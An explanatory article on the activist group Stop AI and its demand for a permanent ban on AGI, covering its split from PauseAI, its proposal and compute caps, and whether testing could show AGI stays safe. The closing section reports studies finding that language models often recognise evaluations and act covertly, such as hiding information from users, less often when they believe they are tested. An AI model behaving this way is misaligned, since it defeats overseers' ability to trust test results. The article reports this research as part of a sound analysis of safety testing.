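# Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence

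## How Stop AI began, and what separates "never" from "not yet" (2023–2024)

Stop AI is an activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds a human across all domains. The group formed in 2024 and is based in Oakland, according to Wikipedia's *Stop AI*. It is known mainly for civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Larger campaigns also want companies to stop building ever more capable systems, but unlike Stop AI, they would let the work resume once someone had shown it to be safe.

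Stop AI is a small group. Its event page for one of its protests at OpenAI lists 42 attendees. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the group had five co-leaders in April 2026. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* ranks it as the most radical of these groups.

News reports name two founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, whose ages Goldman gives as 27 and 45. Reichstadter had been protesting for years. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes his two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the Miami-Dade County mayor in April 2022, and the 28 hours he spent on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., that June, after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Kirchner had already been campaigning against AGI under the name "No AGI". Stop AI's press release of 16 April 2025 lists Kirchner and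 Reichstadter as co-founders (Stop AI, 2025), but its release of 24 July adds Derek Allen (Stop AI, 2025).

Remmelt Ellen had a less visible part. In October 2024 Ellen wrote *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* as an organiser, calling Kirchner and Reichstadter "co-organisers". By 2026 Morgan was describing Ellen as an adviser. The post annotates one of the group's press releases, and it is a useful early document because Ellen publicly disagrees with the release. For instance, the release warned that AGI might arrive that same year, and Ellen answered that this made no sense.

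### What would end the ban

The term AGI has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Stop AI quotes that definition in its press releases. But the group itself uses the term for any smarter-than-human AI, and on its event page it sets the threshold at an AI smarter than all human experts across all technical domains. Its "AGI" therefore covers some of what many other writers call artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly outperforms all human intelligence. In a November 2025 statement, the group named superintelligence as the thing to ban.

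A pause is a halt that its supporters expect to end, either after a set time, such as six months, or once a particular event has happened. A conditional ban lasts until stated conditions are met, however long that takes. A permanent ban has no conditions under which it would end.

The clearest conditional demand comes from PauseAI, the larger protest network from which Stop AI's founders came. Its *FAQ* calls for a ban on more powerful general AI systems until people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports a similar demand from celebrities and scientists for a halt until superintelligence is "proven safe and controllable".

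Suppose that in 2040 a team of mathematicians proves that a particular AGI design will always stay within the limits people set for it. Independent inspectors find no error in the proof, and elected governments vote to take charge of the system. This would meet PauseAI's conditions and end its ban. Under Stop AI's demand, the design would still be illegal, because the ban has no clause that a proof could satisfy. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to "permanently ban" development to prevent extinction, mass job loss and "many other problems", and the proof would address only the risk of extinction.

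(A parliament can of course repeal any law, and a state can leave a treaty. "Permanent" describes what the campaigners ask for and what they would accept in exchange for going home.)

The two demands are closer in practice than the slogans suggest, and how close depends on why someone says "never". In Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, one protester argued that the company has no proof that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever, and that without such proof "they should never build it". This argument is conditional, despite the word "never". Ellen's post similarly argues that nobody should develop AGI if nobody can guarantee that the long-term risk stays below some tiny threshold. Ellen also believes that no such guarantee is possible, and that belief makes the ban permanent. Someone who reasons this way would no longer have a reason for a permanent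 ban if they were shown a sound proof.

Kirchner also had an objection that a safety proof would not answer, so it would still stand in the 2040 example. He spoke of a "psychological threat" because people draw meaning from their work, and an AGI that did everything for everyone would take that away. PauseAI (2024), on its page for a protest he helped to organise, noted that this threat "applies even if AGI doesn't kill us". This kind of objection makes a ban permanent on principle, whereas Ellen's argument makes it permanent only because of a prediction about what science can achieve.

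A conditional pause could also become permanent. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American organisation PauseAI US, said in The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* in early 2024 that she would stop advocating a pause if someone solved safety. Asked about a 50-year pause, she answered that if those years brought no progress, it would seem clearer "that you should stop", since there would be no safe way to proceed. Her "not yet" can therefore last as long as Stop AI's "never", but the two positions differ in how their holders would respond if safety were solved.

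### From a six-month letter to a protest network

The campaigns began with a much more modest request. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported the terms in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Companies could keep refining their existing systems. During the pause, laboratories and academics were to write shared safety protocols that outside experts could audit, and governments were to build up regulators able to track advanced AI and the data centres that train it. If the companies would not pause, governments were to impose a moratorium.

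The letter combined a fixed pause with a conditional one. The signatories asked for six months, but also wrote that more powerful systems should come only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive". They did not specify who would have to be confident, how to measure a model's "power", or how outsiders would verify that training had stopped. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the company Landing AI, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He thought it was unworkable unless governments stepped in, which he considered even worse. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter added to the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms that people were already suffering.

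Two months later, in May 2023, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht and took its name from the letter. The group dropped the letter's six-month limit but kept its condition. Goldman writes that PauseAI's first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked at a think tank, organised protests in San Francisco that year. About 25 people protested outside Meta's offices against the company's release of its language models for anyone to download. Another protest took place in a park ahead of the British government's AI safety summit.

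Stop AI could have endorsed most of what Elmore was arguing by the time of the Inside View interview. By "pause" she then meant an indefinite global halt on anything significantly more advanced than existing AI, ideally under a treaty. She rejected the "surgical pause", the proposal to wait and halt development when a halt would do the most good. She argued that nobody knows when that is, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She also wanted to shift the burden of proof. She thought people in technology assume a right to build whatever they like unless someone gives a huge reason not to, and that governments should instead stop them first and then find out whether the technology is safe.

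PauseAI was much stricter about methods. Morgan reports that its code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law. In a statement that accompanies WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*, PauseAI US says its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and within the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site before a protest. They check the signs and turn some away, such as those with blood in the artwork, and assign one volunteer to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

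### The joint protest of February 2024

Kirchner and Reichstadter met on PauseAI's Discord server. Before they founded a group together, Kirchner worked openly with PauseAI US. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI and No AGI held a joint protest at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco over the company's military work. Transformer calls No AGI an informal hashtag, while PauseAI US says that Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under that name. No AGI may never have involved many people besides Kirchner. In January, OpenAI had removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later the press reported that it was taking the Pentagon as a client. Dozens of people came to the protest, which was timed for when employees would be leaving work.

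The best early evidence on "never" and "not yet" comes from VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, in which a reporter asked both organisers what they wanted. Elmore asked for a global, indefinite pause on frontier development "until it's safe". Kirchner said that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". He wanted research to turn to whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, because that would keep human thought "at the forefront of intelligence". VentureBeat reported that PauseAI was open to AGI if someone could develop it safely, while No AGI was against creating it at all.

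Kirchner already wanted AGI never to be built in February 2024, when he spoke at a legal rally held under PauseAI US's rules and Stop AI had not yet blocked any doors. Stop AI adopted the demand with little change. Its written proposal includes a sentence about human thought always remaining in front, which closely resembles what Kirchner told VentureBeat. WIRED also quotes a 2024 Stop AI press release in which an organiser, identifiable from the group's later statement as Kirchner, says he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. He adds that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but is not radical to the general public, "and neither is stopping AGI development altogether".

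### Two accounts of the split

The founders and PauseAI parted some time between that rally and the autumn of 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, explaining that the two men wanted civil disobedience that broke the law. In its statement, PauseAI US says its leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal direct action, "such as chaining themselves to the doors of OpenAI" and obstructing the way out, and that the two founded Stop AI for this reason. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since.

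Nobody on the founders' side mentions an expulsion. In Morgan's account, which draws on a long conversation with Reichstadter, the pair bonded over civil resistance and direct action, found that PauseAI did not allow them, and started a group that did. They thought lawful protest was too weak for a danger of this size. They turned to Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), a classic catalogue of methods that includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and deliberately seeking imprisonment. The October 2024 press release claims that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of offices and data centres. Ellen interprets this claim much more modestly, saying that a few people at the gate could make trouble for OpenAI and draw attention, after which many communities would have to act together to restrict the companies'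 data, hardware and customers.

All these accounts were given well after the quarrel, and Elmore's need some caution. PauseAI US published its statement in November 2025, after OpenAI had locked down its offices over an alleged threat from Kirchner. Elmore spoke to Fortune days after an attempt to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when reporters were again asking about her group. Both times she had good reason to stress that she had thrown the lawbreakers out. It is still unclear whether they were expelled or left first. But the two sides agree on what the quarrel was about, and they had no obvious motive to coordinate. The rule was also older than the quarrel. One part of the Inside View interview, which Elmore gave before the February rally, is headed "Pause AI Doesn't Advocate For Disruptions Or Violence".

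### Was the quarrel about "never"?

The disagreement over "never" and "not yet" probably didn't cause the split with PauseAI, at least not directly. In none of these accounts does anyone leave PauseAI, or get expelled, over how long a ban should last. PauseAI US did refuse to accept the use of chains. But in February 2024 it had organised a protest with a man whose campaign was called No AGI, and the press reported both aims side by side, which suggests that both parties could tolerate the difference.

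Kirchner is on record saying "never" before the blockades began. For Reichstadter, the lawbreaking came first, by about two years and for other causes. Morgan reports that Reichstadter had worried about powerful AI since college, and more so after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but it is unclear how long he thought a ban should last in 2023. Stop AI seems to have combined Kirchner's existing demand with Reichstadter's existing method. This is an inference from a handful of interviews, and Kirchner may well have wanted to block doors earlier than anyone reported.

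Urgency does not cleanly separate the two groups either. Stop AI's 2024 release warned of AGI within the year, and PauseAI's *FAQ* tells readers to "act as if we have very little time left". Much the same alarm led PauseAI to lobby politicians and keep the pavement clear, and led Kirchner and Reichstadter to sit down in front of the gate.

Demanding a permanent ban could still have made the second choice easier. A campaign for a pause needs researchers to work on safety during the pause, officials to set the test, and eventually companies that submit to it. Blocking a company's doors could alienate these allies, but a campaign for a permanent ban needs them less and so has less to lose. Kirchner and Reichstadter did not give this as their reason for leaving PauseAI in any of the accounts above, and it is a conjecture about why the two choices remained combined once they had made them.

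### Main events, 2023–2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the open letter for a six-month pause.
- **May 2023:** Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht.
- **12 February 2024:** PauseAI and Kirchner's No AGI protest together, and legally, at OpenAI.
- **2024:** Kirchner and Reichstadter break with PauseAI and found Stop AI.
- **October 2024:** Stop AI announces a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance gate for the 21st.
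- **February 2025:** Police arrest three protesters, Reichstadter among them, for blocking OpenAI's doors.
- **August 2025:** Reichstadter leaves Stop AI amid internal disputes; the group later says that it removed him.
- **September 2025:** Reichstadter holds a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, another San Francisco AI company.
- **October 2025:** Scientists and public figures call for a halt to superintelligence until it is proven safe.
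- **Early November 2025:** An investigator serves Altman with a subpoena on stage, for the trial of Stop AI members.
- **Late November 2025:** Stop AI expels Kirchner over an alleged assault on another member; he disappears, and OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices.
- **December 2025:** Reichstadter goes to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI, as reported in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.
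- **April 2026:** After the attempted firebombing of Altman's home, Stop AI and PauseAI condemn the attack and say that the suspect was never a member.
- **From June 2026:** The trespass case over the OpenAI blockades comes to trial, and Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's organisers, goes to jail.

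## What the permanent ban would prohibit (2024–2025)

The "Stop AI Proposal" is the fullest account of what the group wants. Stop AI wrote it in August 2024, without naming an author, and last edited it on 2 February 2025. The proposal opens with a call to ban smarter-than-human AI, but several of its seven demands would also apply to software that is not smarter than humans.

### Models, companies and chips

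Stop AI's first demand, the core of the ban, is that governments force AI companies to shut down everything related to creating general-purpose models, destroy the existing models, and permanently ban the development of new ones. The group counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4, a threshold well below its own definition of AGI. Stop AI wants to ban this whole class of models because GPT-4 can learn tasks that nobody specifically programmed it to perform. The group argues that a system with this ability could in principle learn to do AI research, then repeatedly improve its own design until it became a superintelligence.

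In 2024, the ban would have prohibited ChatGPT and its main competitors. It would now cover nearly every chatbot on sale, because developers matched GPT-4 with much smaller models long ago. PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal, so the two campaigns disagree about both what to ban and how long to ban it.

Under the second demand, governments would disband any company that works only on general-purpose AI, along with the relevant divisions of larger companies. OpenAI would close, while a company like Google would lose its AI laboratory and keep its other businesses. The third demand would have governments track computer hardware as closely as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off any company that tries to build a general-purpose model. Stop AI doesn't specify which chips to track or who would inspect the data centres. Chips would be much harder to track than nuclear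 supplies, because enriched uranium comes from a few plants, whereas shops sell gamers graphics cards that can also train neural networks.

### Generated media and other present harms

Stop AI's broadest demand, which has little to do with AGI, is for governments to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video "entirely" and destroy all such existing content worldwide. The group objects to fake videos of politicians, scams, pornography that uses the faces of children or of people who never consented, and models that copy the work of writers and artists. But it makes no exception for harmless uses and sets no minimum model size. Taken literally, the ban would cover machine translation, suggested replies on phones, and synthetic voices for people who can no longer speak.

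An order to destroy every AI-generated text would also be very hard to enforce, because officials could not know which texts were AI-generated. Stop AI itself warns readers that they cannot know whether the proposal they are reading is AI-generated.

This part of the proposal also includes narrower bans. Governments would ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and censorship, and would ban developers from releasing large models for anyone to download. Members of a profession could vote by majority to ban an AI tool for a given purpose, to preserve their jobs. Governments would also ban AI in any field where biased training data makes it do more harm than good, such as insurance, where a model might wrongly deny a claim because of someone's race or age.

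The bans on job-threatening tools and on biased systems are conditional, since a profession could vote again and a developer could fix the bias. Stop AI included conditions in those bans, so it probably left them out of the AGI ban on purpose.

Parts of this list would be redundant if the first demand succeeded. Governments would already have destroyed the general-purpose tools that professions would vote on, and no large models would be left to download. Stop AI doesn't explain the overlap. These items make more sense as interim goals, which would fit the piecemeal restrictions that Ellen had in mind in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*.

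Stop AI also demands that governments make sure AI never infringes the rights to vote, assemble and speak freely, and that they listen to the public, which it says already wants AI development to stop. It cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. These figures are weak evidence of support for the proposal, because slowing down is different from stopping, and people who want regulators to prevent superintelligence may well want to keep ChatGPT.

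### What the regulators must believe

The proposal includes no way to end the ban, such as a review date, a safety test that a developer could pass, or a public vote. Stop AI's stated reason is that no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever.

The fourth demand would make the ban even harder to lift. Stop AI wants a new US federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and sets three requirements for its members. They must not benefit from AI's development. They must understand the technology at an expert level, so that they don't have to rely on companies to explain and report their own work. "Most importantly", they must believe that the control problem (how to keep an AI more capable than people within limits that people set) cannot be solved. Stop AI argues that officials without this belief would fail to do what a permanent ban requires.

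In the 2040 example, the mathematicians would have to take their safety proof to this agency, whose officials must all believe that no such proof can exist. An official who found the proof convincing would no longer qualify for the job. Because the agency could never accept even a sound proof, outsiders could not tell from a rejection whether the proof was sound.

Officials often come to share the views of the industry they oversee, especially if they depend on it for information or hope to work in it later, so the rules on conflicts of interest and expertise are sensible. Agencies also tend to hire people who support their purpose. But an official could support the ban on AGI and enforce it faithfully while thinking that someone might solve the control problem in fifty years. Stop AI would exclude this official, presumably because such a person might one day recommend lifting the ban.

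Few experts would qualify for the job, because it requires believing that controlling AGI is impossible. In its press release of 24 July 2025, Stop AI cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers who, by the group's account, gave AGI a 19% chance of causing human extinction. Anyone who thought control was impossible would presumably give a much higher figure, so most of these researchers probably don't believe it.

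### The two compute caps

Officials can test a model's capabilities only after training, so Stop AI also proposes a compute cap, a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a neural network. (A neural network is a program of many connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights.) The first cap would be 10²⁵ FLOP, which the group says is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Governments would immediately destroy any network trained with more.

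The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to decide which models to supervise, whereas Stop AI would have governments delete them. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as a "systemic risk" under the Act unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer can keep selling the model but must notify the European Commission, test the model, work to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, and the count has certainly grown since.

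The 10²⁵ cap already had a gap when Stop AI last edited the proposal. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per active weight for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

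6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a third of the cap. The model would be illegal because it is as capable as GPT-4, but a regulator who only counted operations would allow it.

Stop AI expected any fixed cap to fail eventually, because more efficient methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. As a precaution, the group therefore proposes a second cap of 10¹² FLOP, ten trillion times lower than the first.

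To justify this number, Stop AI compares it with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The proposal gives Watson's power as 80 teraFLOPS, but its reference list entry for Watson is blank. That figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, whereas the cap limits the total number of operations in a training run. A machine as fast as Watson would reach the cap in an eightieth of a second. The mistake is easy to make because people use "FLOPS" for both quantities, and the proposal's list of acronyms defines it only as "Floating Point Operations".

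What could anyone still train with 10¹² operations? A good test is LeNet-5, a network that Yann LeCun and three colleagues published in 1998. It recognises handwritten digits, and banks used systems of this kind to read cheques. LeNet-5 has about 341,000 connections. For each training image, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per connection to produce an answer, and then about twice that work again to correct the weights, which comes to six operations per connection. LeCun's team had 60,000 images and went through them 20 times:

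6 × 341,000 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP

A 1998 program that reads single digits would therefore be two and a half times over the limit. LeCun's earlier network, which read digits from American postcodes in 1989, would be legal. Training it took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, based on its 64,660 connections and 23 passes through 7,291 images. A literal cap of 10¹² FLOP would take neural networks back to roughly the early 1990s.

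| Neural network | Year | Training FLOP (approximate) | Compared with the 10¹² cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's postcode reader | 1989 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | one fifteenth |
| LeNet-5, a digit reader | 1998 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 2.5 times |
| AlexNet, which labels photographs | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 trillion times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 trillion times |

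Stop AI applies the lower cap to systems "trained using more than this amount of compute", which can only mean total compute, though the group may have intended to limit the speed of machines.

The low number still has a serious rationale, because a permanent cap has to withstand every future improvement in algorithms, while a cap that supports a pause has to work only until the pause ends. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model equal to GPT-4 would fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10¹² after 43 halvings, or about 29 years.

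The trend would surely break down long before then. With 10¹² operations, a developer could train a model of one million weights on about 170,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and nobody knows how to build anything like GPT-4 that way. But the calculation shows how making a ban permanent pushes the cap far below any system that is dangerous today. Even so, Stop AI claims only that the 10¹² cap would keep a safe distance from general-purpose AI "at least for a little while".

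### "Infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction"

The obvious objection is that this ban is far too broad. A 10¹² cap would outlaw modern speech recognition, the neural networks that banks use to detect fraud, and those that look for tumours in medical scans. None of these could plausibly become a superintelligence. Stop AI writes that it does not necessarily want to ban all AI, only what it must to keep humanity alive, and that the lower cap would allow some innovation in specialised tools. Judging by the LeNet-5 calculation, the cap would allow almost none, at least with neural networks.

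The group anticipated part of this objection. It first proposes phasing out existing systems above the lower cap slowly, to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. But in the same sentence it says governments should instead move swiftly, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

Hardly anyone would dispute that ranking, but to support the cap, Stop AI also needs to show that governments must choose between the two. Even if governments had already destroyed every model at GPT-4's level, closed the companies and put the chips under guard, the cap would also require a quick ban on digit readers and fraud detectors. Stop AI doesn't estimate how much that further ban would reduce the chance of extinction, and it is hard to see how the reduction could be more than tiny.

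A defender might answer that extinction is so bad that lowering its probability by even one in a million could justify an enormous sacrifice. But the same reasoning would justify a cap of 10¹¹, or 10⁶, or a ban on computers, so it doesn't support stopping at 10¹². It also leaves out the harm of a collapse. People would die if hospitals and power grids failed, and many others would lose their jobs, which is one of the harms the group wants to prevent. A government that caused this would also struggle to stay in office, and a permanent ban needs governments to keep enforcing it.

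Stop AI may never have taken the lower cap very seriously. The mix-up over Watson suggests that nobody worked out what the cap would forbid, and the group left it out of its public appeals. In its press release of 16 April 2025, Stop AI demands a permanent ban on AGI and the shutdown of OpenAI and all other projects working towards it, but does not mention compute caps or AI-generated media.

### From AGI to superintelligence

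Stop AI's public wording hardly changed in the first seven months of 2025. Fox LA reported that the protesters at the February blockade wanted the government to ban AGI permanently, and the group repeated its April demand word for word in its July release. In a listing for another protest that year, Stop AI asked the US government in particular to close every company building AGI. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* quotes a post on X by the group making the same demand.

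But in these releases, Stop AI was already arguing about something stronger than AGI. In July, it wrote that nobody could have experimental evidence that a system "smarter than all of humanity" would stay safe, and in the next sentence it demanded a ban on AGI. Under the definitions in the group's own proposal, such a system would be a superintelligence.

The wording of the demand changed along with Stop AI's leadership. The group elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as its leader in autumn 2025, the same year it parted with both founders. According to Morgan, the group began to talk about more than extinction after Hall's election. He told The Daily Californian that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". In November, the group called for a ban on superintelligence. The clearest recent version of the demand in the group's own words, pinned to its Bluesky page by January 2026,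 called for "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence" (Stop AI, 2026).

Journalists have since described the demand in several ways. In February 2026, Morgan described it as a permanent and binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that members called for a full stop to the development of both. After the verdict, Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* described it simply as a ban on "AI". In August, IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reported that Kaufmyn wanted a global ban on the race to superintelligence. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* described the February 2025 blockade as a protest against superintelligence, although the protesters had demanded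 a ban on AGI.

As written, the newer wording would prohibit much less. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. GPT-4 falls far short of this, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave it legal, along with AI-generated pictures, fraud detectors and even an AGI that only matched a person.

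The practical difference may be small, though. In its proposal, the group wrote that AGI can "quickly morph into" superintelligence. Anyone who believes this would have to stop development some way short of superintelligence, and the Bluesky statement does not specify where. Members were still calling for an end to AGI development when Kaufmyn's trial opened. The group does not accept models at GPT-4's level or withdraw the compute caps in any of these later statements. The most likely explanation is that Stop AI adopted a narrower slogan without deciding to change what the ban would cover.

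The new term also brought the group's language closer to that of better-known campaigners. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the scientists and celebrities who called for a conditional halt in October 2025 also named superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, likewise proposes a halt until AI development can proceed without the risks, and would preserve access to current, safe applications. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026 and announced legislation for a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

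Stop AI changed what it wanted to ban and began addressing its demand to the whole world instead of only the US government, but it kept the word "permanent". Individual members can sound less strict. When Morgan asked Kaufmyn about her goal for the group, she said she wanted people to stand up to billionaires and demand that they stop building "harmful technologies that could destroy our lives when we are telling them not to". Her objection is that the public has not consented, and the public could in principle consent later.

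## The claim that no test could show AGI will stay safe

Stop AI gives its main reason for "never" in its written proposal. AGI might cure cancer or fix climate change, but Stop AI argues that building it for those benefits makes no sense without proof that it "will stay safe forever". Nobody could get experimental evidence of that, the group continues, "so we should never build it". Written out as premises, the argument is:

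1. Building AGI is acceptable only with proof that it will stay safe forever.
2. No experiment can prove that an AGI will stay safe forever.
3. Therefore nobody should ever build AGI.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the second premise rules out only experimental proof, and a mathematical proof would still satisfy the first. In its October 2024 press release, the group covered both kinds by saying that nobody could prove "experimentally or mathematically" that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to human extinction. But it also drew a much stronger conclusion from this, that the chance of AGI causing extinction is greater than 99%.

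In the annotated version, Ellen called that step "a reasoning leap" and tried to repair it word by word. On "experimentally", Ellen wrote that nobody can show in advance that AGI is safe, because there is no AGI yet to test. On "mathematically", Ellen argued that nobody can soundly model how self-modifying machinery will affect the whole world around it over time. The word "eventually" matters most for the 99% figure. Engineers know that complex machines fail in unexpected ways when they interact with their surroundings. Ellen expected an AGI that had taken over people's jobs and begun to manage their environment to keep failing too, with the failures building up towards lethality at "some unknown rate".

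Ellen's point about "experimentally" can't support a permanent ban, since it is true of every new kind of machine until someone builds one. Developers can also test weaker systems on the way to AGI. Stop AI needs a reason why tests would be inadequate even on a finished AGI, and statistics provides a good one.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

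(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons. After 300 operations of one kind without a death, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1%.

For an AGI, a trial could be one system running for one year. To show that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million, testers would need about three million system-years without a failure. A million copies could complete these in three years, but copies of one model share the same flaws, so their trials would not be independent. Three years of testing would also miss any failure that takes forty years to develop. If the failure is human extinction, testers could not risk even one, so they would have to watch for smaller failures in a contained setting and argue that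 these predict extinction.

Engineers ran into much the same problem with aircraft software. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a computer allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the computer would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

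Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But the failures tend not to be independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing can easily miss joint failures. If they happen once in ten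 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show none. The same problem affects any plan to keep AGI safe by having several AIs check each other, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove a model of very high reliability but can never prove it. Their conclusion is close to Stop AI's second premise, though neither of them was campaigning for any ban.

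Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about a system, and it then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

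After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. After 100 years, it has a 10% chance of lasting another 900. As the further period *t* grows, the chance falls towards zero, so no test, however long, would give the observer confidence that the system would never fail.

This result assumes that every system has some failure rate above zero, but a system might have no dangerous fault at all. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), puts more weight on this "probability of perfection" and says it could be useful for systems that have to run for a long time. Tests can raise this probability, but only by giving evidence against faults that would show up during the test. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that an AGI has no dangerous fault, and that any fault would cause a failure about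 once a century. After 300 years without a failure, they should be about 95% confident that there is none. But if a fault would cause a failure only once in a million years, the same 300 years should leave them at about 50%.

Stop AI is right that no test can prove an AGI will stay safe forever. Tests can still provide evidence, but people who want more confidence than tests alone justify need other reasons to trust the design.

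### Tests that a model can recognise

These calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are representative of real use. By 2011, computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests, and they were more concerned about whether the test equipment could be trusted.

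AI adds a new difficulty, because a model may notice that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83. The human baseline was 0.92. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

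Schoen and colleagues found that models often behave differently when they notice a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The *n* in the 3/*n* rule should therefore include only trials that the model could not distinguish from real use, and nobody knows how to count those.

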